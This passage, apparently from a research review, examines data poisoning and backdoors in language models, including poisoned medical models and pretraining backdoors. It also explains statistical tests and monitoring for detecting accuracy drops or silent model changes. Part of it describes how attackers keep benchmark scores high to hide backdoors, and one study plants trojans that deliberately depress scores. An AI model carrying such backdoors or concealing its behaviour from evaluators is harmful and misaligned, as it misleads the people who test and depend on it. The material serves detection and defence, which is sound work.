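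Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives the p-value as 0.038, so if the poison had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong in about one of every 26 experiments. This is modest evidence, especially because the researchers tried several doses. The effect at 0.001% may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more training runs before anyone treats that dose as a threshold.

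The poisoned models matched the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, according to a passage from the article that TechSpot quotes. Exams might miss this kind of harm for two reasons. MedMCQA, the largest, has 4,183 questions on more than 2,000 healthcare topics, and the poison in any one model concerned at most ten. The exams also ask a model to choose between given answers, whereas the reviewers found the harm in free text. A model may repeat a false claim when writing about a vaccine and still choose the correct option from a list.

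The tests were also rather insensitive. Two of the five benchmarks have only 265 and 272 questions. At 30% accuracy, a score on so few questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of nearly three percentage points, so two equally good models could easily differ by five or six. Models this small probably score not far above guessing on professional exams, so their scores have little room to fall. An unchanged score from these models is therefore weaker evidence than one from a model that can pass the exam.

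The researchers tried three common remedies, and none significantly reduced the harmful content. They instructed the models to follow evidence-based medicine, gave them relevant abstracts retrieved from a medical database, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. But the first two remedies rely on a model's ability to follow instructions and use supplied text, and these models had never been trained as assistants.

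### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The check that did catch the misinformation doesn't use exam questions. A knowledge graph is a list of facts in the form of triplets, such as "drug A / may treat / disease B". According to the supplement to Alber and colleagues' article, theirs contained 416,302 triplets about 21,706 medical concepts. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as triplets.
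2. A smaller model finds the closest matching concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the matched triplet in the graph and treats the claim as false if it is missing. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the verdict.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). It does not need a clean copy of the model, because it compares the model's answers with recorded medical knowledge. This helps someone who has downloaded the first release of a model and has no earlier version to test it against.

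However, the precision depends on how many of the test passages were harmful, and the other figures in the supplement make it possible to work this out. The check gave the right verdict on 78.1% of passages, so it was wrong on 21.9%. If h is the harmful share, the check missed 0.081h of all passages and falsely flagged 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225h. Then

0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219, which gives h ≈ 0.71

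About 71% of the test passages were harmful and 29% were harmless. False alarms made up 16% of all passages, so the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones (0.16/0.29 ≈ 0.56). Figures for a manual variant of the procedure imply a lower false-alarm rate, about 22%.

Harmful passages would be much rarer in practice. Suppose 70 passages in every 1,000 are harmful, which is close to the share of incorrect answers that TechSpot reports at the smallest dose. The automatic check would catch 64 of them but also flag about 520 of the 930 harmless ones, so only about one in nine flagged passages would be harmful. A hospital could not easily use this check to filter individual answers.

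It might work better for comparing two models. If poison raised the harmful share by 4.8 percentage points, the flagged share would rise by about 1.7 points (4.8 × (0.92 − 0.56)). A tester would need thousands of passages from each model to distinguish that rise from chance, but a model can easily write that many, whereas the number of exam questions is limited.

### A closer look at "similar" scores

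*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested targeted poisoning during fine-tuning. The researchers used 1,000 summaries of real patients' hospital notes for training and 200 for testing. The poisoned answers advised patients against the COVID-19 vaccine, recommended a dangerous drug combination, or ordered unnecessary scans. For each of these three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o entirely on poisoned answers and another on clean answers to the same notes. They then tested both copies on three medical benchmarks.

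Yang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the models' ability on other tasks "appears unaffected or minimally affected". The last column of the table below shows each change divided by its standard error, calculated from the errors they report for the two scores.

| Poisoned task | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
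| Vaccine | MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | −3.06 | −1.9 |
| Vaccine | MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | −3.70 | −3.7 |
| Vaccine | PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | −2.00 | −0.9 |
| Drugs | MedQA | 80.83% | 80.20% | −0.63 | −0.4 |
| Drugs | MedMCQA | 73.06% | 71.72% | −1.34 | −1.4 |
| Drugs | PubMedQA | 67.70% | 61.20% | −6.50 | −3.1 |
| Scans | MedQA | 80.20% | 81.46% | +1.26 | +0.8 |
| Scans | MedMCQA | 72.36% | 72.70% | +0.34 | +0.4 |
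| Scans | PubMedQA | 61.60% | 64.30% | +2.70 | +1.3 |

The vaccine model's 3.70-point fall on MedMCQA stands out. The two scores have standard errors of 0.68 and 0.72, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.68² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.99, and the fall is about 3.7 times that. If the choice of questions were the only source of chance, a gap this large would appear about once in 5,000 comparisons, far more than the nine in the table.

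The reported errors measure how much a score would vary if the same model had answered a different sample of questions, but not how much it would vary between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same clean data, with the examples in a different order, produces models with slightly different scores. With only one clean and one poisoned model for each task, nobody can tell how much of a gap comes from the poison and how much from this variation. If the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of just 1.1 points, the fall on MedMCQA would shrink from 3.7 standard errors to two.

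The three clean models give a rough idea of the variation, although they were trained on different tasks. On PubMedQA, they ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so the 6.5-point fall for the drug task may mean only that its clean counterpart happened to score well. On MedMCQA, the clean models were within 1.2 points of each other and all scored well above the poisoned vaccine model, which makes real damage more likely there. A model that learns to argue against standard medical advice on one subject might also become less reliable on others, but the table neither proves this nor rules it out. Several clean and several poisoned runs for each task would help, as would a paired test, since both models answered the same questions.

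Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what the poison did. The clean vaccine model recommended vaccination for 99.5% of the test patients, and the poisoned one for 20.4%. The poisoned scans model ordered an ultrasound for 97.0% of patients, compared with 49.5% for the clean one, yet it scored higher than the clean model on all three benchmarks.

The content of the poison also affects how far scores fall. Every training example for Yang and colleagues' models was poisoned, yet no benchmark score fell by more than 6.5 points. In Scaria and colleagues' experiment, mismatching every answer reduced accuracy to zero. Yang and colleagues' poisoned answers were fluent, relevant medical text that was wrong about one thing, so training on them would teach the model few other errors.

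Yang and colleagues report changes in behaviour but no benchmark scores for the open-weight models they tested. The changes were at least as large as those in GPT-4o, which is a closed model. Six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights recommended the vaccine to between 87% and 100% of patients when trained on clean answers, and to between 1% and 13% when trained on poisoned ones. Recommendations of the dangerous drug combination rose from at most 5.5% to at least 74%.

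One of the six, Llama 2 70B, shows why a clean version is needed for comparing behaviour as well as scores. Before any fine-tuning, the model recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients, so the poisoned version's 2.5% is a small change from the original. The version trained on clean answers, which is what the developer would have got without the poison, recommended it to 86.6%.

### Scores that don't move

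In the experiment with poisoned poems, the small changes in general benchmark scores did not indicate how well the attack worked. Among the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B's scores changed the most, by an average of two points, but the attack worked least often on it. The attack's peak success rate was highest on Qwen 3 8B, whose scores changed by an average of 0.8 points.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack poisons examples of reasoning on one subject to change answers on another. Its success rate rose from zero with clean data to more than 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. Benchmark accuracy remained stable at every level of poisoning and was consistently higher than the base model's. As with the agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned, a comparison of the poisoned model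 with only the base model would have shown an improvement.

Backdoors planted in pretraining change benchmark scores even less. Hu and colleagues tested the 4B models behind their command-running agents on standard benchmarks of common sense and school science. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The difference was less than one point at all three model sizes. The finished poisoned agents also wrote terminal commands about as well as clean ones. The 4B agents with the stronger form of poison matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent, and chose the right first word more often (67.2% against 64.6%).

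Each size had only one clean training run, so these figures cannot exclude a slight loss of ability, but they do rule out a loss large enough for an ordinary regression test to detect. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) also found no loss on language-model benchmarks after poisoning pretraining data, even though the models learned a secret that never appeared in the training text.

### Why an attacker protects the score

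An attacker who plants a backdoor has reasons to keep the clean score high. People choose models partly by their benchmark results, so few will use a backdoored model that scores badly. A fall in the score after an update may also lead the developer to investigate or return to an earlier checkpoint. Protecting the score is easy when the trigger is rare in ordinary text. The attacker can also run the public benchmarks before releasing the model and try again with less poison if the score has dropped.

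Some attackers could even raise a poisoned model's score. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* calls the improvement in benchmark results that makes tampered training attractive to others "adoption gain". When the attacker's training data was independent of the benchmark, adding more poison reduced this gain on every task. In other scenarios, the attacker built the poisoned data by repeating or paraphrasing the benchmark's test questions. On two of the tests, one of general knowledge and one of classifying tweets, the gain and the attack success rate then generally grew with the amount of poison. A tester can guard against this by keeping some questions private so that attackers can't train on them.

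The published experiments probably overstate how reliably backdoors leave benchmark scores unchanged. Researchers who design these attacks usually count a stable clean score as part of success, so they have reason to adjust the amount of poisoned data and the training until they get one. A careless attacker may not check the score, and someone carrying out a degradation attack wants it to fall. A regression test can catch either attack, but is least likely to catch an attacker who has already run the same benchmark.

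A model with a low score may still have the ability being tested. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack*, a 2026 workshop paper, researchers deliberately lowered the scores of 15 models on six benchmarks. After brief fine-tuning, the scores were between 64% and 142% of their original level.

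## The statistics of detecting a fall in accuracy

A benchmark score can vary slightly between runs of the same model, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when a fall is too large to be chance. The simplest rule combines the standard errors of the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. A test that compares the answers question by question can detect much smaller falls. Kübler and colleagues presented such a test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They designed it for models that had been compressed or served in a new way, but the arithmetic is the same when the suspected cause is poisoning.

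### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose an old and a new version of a model each answer the same 10,000 questions. Every question falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | d = 5,480 | b = 520 |
| Old version wrong | c = 430 | a = 3,570 |

The old version's accuracy is (d + b)/N, or 60.0%, and the new version's is (d + c)/N, or 59.1%, where N is the number of questions. Subtracting one from the other leaves

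fall in accuracy = (b − c)/N = 90/10,000 = 0.9 points

The 9,050 questions in groups a and d affect both versions' accuracy equally, so only the 950 flips carry information about which version is better.

If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how often 950 fair tosses would produce 520 or more heads. With n = b + c flips, the exact probability is

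p-value = [C(n, b) + C(n, b+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. This is the exact one-sided form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is one-sided because it counts only falls, which halves the p-value when accuracy has dropped. By convention, testers often treat a p-value below 5% as significant. Four flips, all to wrong, give a p-value of 1/16 and five give 1/32, so the test can never reach that level with fewer than five flips.

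With many flips, a simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. Each flip adds or subtracts one from b − c, so under the coin-toss assumption the standard error of b − c is √(b + c). The fall measured in standard errors is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 90/√950 ≈ 2.9

The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. A test that treated the two runs as independent would have missed the fall. At about 60% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 0.49 points, so the standard error of their difference would be 0.69 points and z would be only 0.9/0.69 ≈ 1.3.

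The second calculation is wrong because it counts the difficulty of the questions as noise. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both versions score lower, and the difference between them barely changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two versions tend to get the same questions wrong. In the example, it reduces the variance by about four-fifths.

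McNemar's test assumes that questions are independent, which is often untrue. A reading benchmark may ask ten questions about one passage, and a version that misreads the passage can get all ten wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. If the flips in the example were grouped as strongly, z would drop from 2.9 to about 1. A tester can account for this by computing the standard error from groups of questions instead of single questions.

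### How small a fall a test can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. Let f be the share of questions that flip, in either direction and for any reason. If the versions are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(f/N), so a true fall of δ is δ·√(N/f) standard errors. Kübler and colleagues derive from this

power ≈ 1 − Φ(t − δ·√(N/f))

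where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The threshold t is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

A tester needs four times as many questions to detect a fall half as large. Random flips also increase the number needed, so no single number applies to every test. For detecting a fall of 0.2 points with 95% probability, the formula gives about 35,000 questions if 1.3% of them flip and about 244,000 if 9% do.

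Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that never flip, because they cost money to run and add nothing to z. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the flips caused by one form of quantisation and 89% of those caused by another.

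This shortcut would be risky when testing for poisoning. Quantisation disturbs answers the model was already unsure of, whereas targeted poisoning can reverse an answer that the clean model always gets right. The procedure would probably remove a question about the capital of Australia early on. A tester could more safely drop only the questions that the old version always gets wrong, because those cannot reveal a fall in accuracy.

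Asking each question several times also increases power. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise from varying answers was typically larger, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. But the repeats should not count as extra questions. If a model gave identical answers in ten reruns and the tester counted each answer as a new question, b and c would both grow tenfold and the p-value would shrink, although the tester had learned nothing.

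Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's scores on each question and use a permutation test. They randomly swap the two versions' averages on some of the questions, recompute the fall, and repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions in which the fall is at least as large as the observed fall.

### Poison that affects one question in a hundred

Targeted poisoning concentrates its damage on a few questions, and the rest of the benchmark dilutes it. Suppose that poison cuts accuracy by 40 points on 1% of a 10,000-question benchmark, and that 2.5% of all questions flip by chance, equally often in each direction. The poison turns 40 right answers wrong, so the total score falls by 0.4 points. Chance adds 125 flips each way. On average, then, b is 165 and c is 125, f is 2.9%, and

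z = 40/√290 ≈ 2.35

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2.35) ≈ 76%

A single test would miss the poison about one time in four, even though it had wrecked the model's answers on its subject.

The fall is easier to detect when the tester scores the 100 affected questions separately. Only two or three of them flip by chance, so z is about 40/√42.5, or 6.1. The slice can include unaffected questions. If it contained 500 questions, of which 100 were affected, z would still be about 5.5. But if the benchmark had only ten questions on the poisoned subject, the same 40-point fall would produce four flips, too few for significance.

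In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found the same effect in a simulated live service where the quality of answers fell slightly on one topic. A monitor that kept a separate tally for each topic detected the fall at all three sampling rates Li tried, while one that pooled all topics never detected it.

More questions also make targeted poisoning easier to detect, provided that the share of questions on the poisoned subject stays the same. Increasing the number of questions from 10,000 to 40,000 raises the power of the test on the total score from 76% to 99.9%.

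Adding more questions does not help detect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them. If the backdoor does not change ordinary answers, δ is zero, and the formula gives a power of 5%, the false-alarm rate, for any N. A larger benchmark of the same kind would therefore not have made it easier to tell apart the near-identical scores of Hu and colleagues' clean and poisoned models.

### Combining several benchmarks

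A tester who runs six benchmarks, or divides one into a hundred slices, has many chances to mistake noise for a fall in accuracy. Published comparisons have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

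Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into a single verdict. One of them, the pooled test, adds b and c across all the benchmarks, treating them as one large benchmark. It is the most powerful of the three when accuracy falls a little on every benchmark, but a large unaffected benchmark can hide a fall on a small one.

The max-drop test computes z for each benchmark and keeps the largest. To estimate how large this maximum would be by chance, a program replaces every flip with a coin toss, finds the new maximum, and repeats the simulation many times. The p-value is the share of simulations whose maximum is at least as large as the observed one. In tests on synthetic data, this method was the most powerful when accuracy had fallen on only one benchmark.

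Fisher's method first calculates a p-value pᵢ for each of T benchmarks and combines them as

χ² = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

If nothing has changed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Fisher's method has intermediate power in both situations.

The max-drop test looks like the best fit for targeted poisoning because the tester doesn't have to guess which slice the attacker chose. If the diluted example had 100 slices of 100 questions each, the largest z among unaffected slices would rarely exceed 3.3, well below the affected slice's 6.1. Unlike the pooled test, the max-drop test depends on how the tester defines the slices, and someone who defines them after seeing which answers changed can make almost any model look poisoned.

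### What the test found in practice

Kübler and colleagues tried their method on versions of Llama and Mistral models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total (five with 20,282 questions for the 70B model). They first ran the 8B model again in four ways that should not affect its answers: with the same setup, with different software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped, but accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 points, and none of the tests showed a significant fall.

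They then tested models that had been modified to run with fewer computing resources, mostly by quantisation. The table gives the results for some of these models and for two of the harmless changes. The cache stores a model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed.

| Change | Questions flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value, pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, identical rerun | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
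| 8B, older processor | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point version | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit integer version | 4.2% | −0.61 | 0.00001 |
| 70B, 4-bit weights | 53.1% | −39.46 | effectively 0 |

The evidence for the fall of 0.29 points in the 70B model with an 8-bit cache is weaker than Kübler and colleagues suggest. They emphasise this fall and conclude that their tests can confidently attribute falls of 0.3% to real degradation. The p-values were 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for the max-drop test and 0.076 for Fisher's method. They counted a model as degraded if any of the three was below 5%, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. Dividing the 5% among the three tests would require a p-value below 1.7%, and this model would not count as degraded.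 Even if the true fall is exactly 0.29 points, the power formula implies that a rerun of the pooled test would detect it only about two times in three. The evidence for the falls of 0.61 and 0.79 points is much stronger.

A fall of 39 points is obvious without a statistical test. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same 4-bit checkpoint with other software, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that vLLM, the program serving the model, probably had a bug. A tester who had inferred sabotage from the score alone would probably have been wrong. A statistical test can establish that accuracy fell, but finding the cause takes a separate investigation.

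### The dispute over counting flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that testers should count how many answers flip between right and wrong, as well as measuring the net change in accuracy. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi models using six quantisation methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. In their view, a model that changes so many answers is no longer the same product, even if its score stays the same.

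The two kinds of flip nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has more ways to stay wrong than to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options. When the margin is small, a slight disturbance can reverse their order, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on a test of academic knowledge but 13.2% of its wrong ones. Somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers typically become right, enough to roughly offset the losses.

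Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations. The 70B model's average grade fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10 after 4-bit compression, and the larger models' grades tended to be lower when there were more flips. However, several smaller models' grades rose after compression. They attribute these gains to noise in the grading, but noise could also account for some of the losses. They acknowledge that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm.

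Kübler and colleagues reply that the 2% limit for a negligible change is arbitrary, and that a paired test often shows that smaller falls are real. They also object that models flip answers when nothing important has changed, so a tester has no natural rate to expect from a healthy model. In their results, the 8-bit floating-point version and the 8-bit cache flipped almost the same share of the 8B model's answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the cache made the model less accurate. A limit of 5% flips would have rejected both, yet passed the 70B model with 8-bit integers, which had clearly got worse.

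Two papers from November 2026 partly answer the second objection by measuring the rate for a healthy model. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4B model on 3,380 questions and found that reordering the questions flipped 1.72% of the results. Seven shortcuts that should not affect the answers flipped between 1.47% and 1.78%, about the same as reordering. An 8-bit cache flipped 3.36%. Compared with one of the baseline runs, the cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.93), although the model had plainly changed.

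Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two models that choose from fixed lists of options. Restarts, different software and other changes unrelated to quantisation altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, while quantising to 4 bits altered 3.5% to 5.8%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version's score fell by only six questions, because 436 decisions got worse and 430 got better.

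The flip rate of a healthy model is uncertain. When Rane restarted the same model three times, flips between pairs of runs ranged from 25 to 62. A rule based on the pair with the fewest flips rejected the third run, though nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs. With software that makes each answer independent of the other requests processed with it, restarts and reorderings produced identical text. The software reduced speed by about 4%, and the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of the results.

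Whether flips or a fall in accuracy matter more depends on the comparison. Someone who pays for an endpoint expects the provider to serve the same weights every day, so an excess of flips is a useful sign of change even when accuracy stays the same. Log probabilities can reveal changes too small to flip any answer. A new version of a model, however, is supposed to differ from the old one. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points on 2,000 questions. Among the questions where a change was measurable, 34% improved and 28% got worse. Because an ordinary update can cause that much turnover, the number of flips between versions is very weak evidence of poisoning.

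A tester might still want to read the flipped questions one by one, in case they share a subject. But a single run does not identify these questions reliably. Cacioli asked each question ten times and compared the results with one run at temperature zero. The single run missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

### Testing again and again

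A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when accuracy has not fallen. Someone who runs 12 independent tests, one a month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). With daily tests, at least one false alarm in a year is practically certain.

Li measured this effect on streams of scores from a language model that repeatedly regraded a fixed set of answers. A common monitoring method runs a test at the 5% significance level on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. This method raised an alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

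The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 365 daily tests, each p-value must then be below 0.014%, which raises the threshold t from 1.645 to about 3.64. In the diluted example, this reduces the power of any one test on the total score from 76% to about 10%. The slice of affected questions has a z of 6.1, well above the new threshold. Even if the tester checked 100 slices every day for a year, the threshold would rise only to about 4.7.

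This correction is wasteful because it judges each day alone and forgets that yesterday's score was also a little low. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z today − k)

The chart subtracts a small allowance, k, each day so that ordinary noise does not build up. The tester raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, as JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* explains. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, according to the statistics software maker SigmaXL, the chart detects a lasting shift of one standard error after about ten runs on average, and false alarms are at least 430 runs apart on average. In the diluted example, z averages 2.35, so S grows by about 1.85 a day and should pass 5 on the third day.

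These figures assume that each day's noise is independent, but comparing every run with the same stored baseline breaks that assumption. If the baseline scored high by luck, every later run will look worse by comparison. About one baseline in six scores too high by at least one standard error of a single run. If it is too high by just one standard error, z would average about 0.7 with no change in the model, S would grow by about 0.2 a day, and the chart would probably give a false alarm within a month. Averaging several baseline runs reduces this risk. Someone who holds the old checkpoint can remove it by running the old and new versions side by side each time, but customers of a closed service usually can't.

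A cumulative-sum chart limits how often false alarms occur but will eventually produce one, whereas an always-valid test limits the chance of ever producing one. To test the claim that nothing has changed, the tester starts with an evidence score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.1 for every answer that flips from right to wrong and by 0.9 for every flip from wrong to right. If both flips are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. Under the rule in *CELEUS* (2026), a tester who waits for the score to reach 1/α (20 for a 5% risk) before raising an alarm has at most a probability α of ever raising a false one, however often they look.

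In the first example, with 520 flips to wrong and 430 to right, the evidence reaches 1.1⁵²⁰ × 0.9⁴³⁰, or about 70. With the diluted poison, it would reach about 13 after one typical day and exceed 160 after two, if the tester also reruns the old version every day. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies the same principle to rankings of several models that are repeatedly tested on one fixed benchmark.

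Li compared an always-valid test with the Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the cumulative-sum chart and was set to give few false alarms. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When a slightly more lenient model replaced the original grader, the always-valid test detected the change in 97% of streams from the first dataset and 83% from the second, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley detector. Li designed the always-valid test, and the older detector might do better on a different kind of change.

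The size of the bets determines how small a lasting fall an always-valid test can detect. With multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, the evidence grows in the long run only if more than about 52.5% of flips are from right to wrong. Suppose a provider moved an unpoisoned model to different processors, which flipped 2.7% of its answers and permanently lowered its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Only about 51% of the flips would be from right to wrong, so the evidence would tend to shrink. A tester who made much smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.01 and 0.99, would probably get an alarm eventually. That alarm would be correct, since accuracy had fallen, but it would not show that the fall was large enough to matter.

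## Monitoring models in service and finding the cause of a drop

A statistical test can show that a model's accuracy has fallen, but it can't identify the cause, which may be poisoned data, an ordinary update, faulty serving software or a flaw in the benchmark. Researchers have found cheap ways to detect that the model behind an endpoint has changed. These methods detect more kinds of change than a benchmark does, but give even less information about the cause.

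### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known report of a model getting worse is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. In the first version of the study, accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

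Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and fine-tuning had changed GPT-4's behaviour, which is easy to alter, but not its underlying capability.

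Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the balanced test, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite, so it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested different composites from Chen and colleagues, which could explain why their results seem to contradict the March score of 84.0%. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0%. It could have got most of those right by checking only the last digit.

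Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt's request to reason step by step. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to four. When Chen and colleagues asked only for a yes or a no, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a fall of 8.6 points instead of 32.9. The programming test had a similar weakness, because it checked whether GPT-4's output would run exactly as written, and the June version had started to add text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure.

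A benchmark with yes-or-no questions therefore needs some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, and the tester should score the two groups separately. On a balanced test, a model that switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" scores 50% both times, even though every answer has changed. The benchmark should also include questions that no shortcut can solve, and the tester should keep the full responses, which in this case would have shown immediately that the reasoning had disappeared. An ordinary update caused a 95-point fall on the original test, which is larger than the drop in most poisoning experiments.

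### One letter, once an hour

OpenAI labelled the March and June versions separately, but a provider can change a model without changing its name. Repeating a benchmark often enough to notice such a change is expensive. DailyBench, a public project, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because of the cost, about $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, replaced the benchmark with a single letter. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers supply on request. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers do at temperature zero. The test therefore compares averages over several earlier and several later requests:

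S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in the replies, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. A permutation test then shows how large S would be by chance. The letter works even though it is unrelated to whatever the provider changed, because fine-tuning or quantisation usually alters weights throughout the model and so slightly changes its response to any prompt.

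To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, either updating all the weights or training an adapter. In others, they deleted a share of the weights or added random noise. The detection score in the table is the probability that comparing an altered model with its original gives a larger test result than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

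| Method | Material | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | One letter, one token in reply | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens in reply | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the log probabilities and the small benchmark overlap, so the overall scores are not enough to conclude that the log probabilities detect changes better. Chauvin and colleagues also made the benchmark more sensitive than a plain regression test by asking each question ten times and adding up the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so that gains could not cancel losses.

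The prices differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Judging by the token counts, the yearly costs cover one request per prompt each hour, but each test in the experiment compared two sets of ten requests. At that price, collecting a new set would take ten hours.

The log probabilities were clearly more sensitive to some changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas the benchmark gave reliable results only at about 6% and model equality testing only at 50%. Every method had difficulty detecting adapter training, which many poisoning experiments have used. In the smallest model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. However, Chauvin and colleagues used the same very small step size for both. People usually train adapters with larger steps, so a poisoned adapter might be easier to detect in practice.

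None of the 290 versions was poisoned. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with GPT-4, so the study measures sensitivity to change, not recognition of an attack. That sensitivity could still help detect a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Testing with the letter "x" might detect the change even if the clean score stayed the same and the tester didn't know the trigger. But the test couldn't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless update, and it would show no change if the model was already poisoned when monitoring began.

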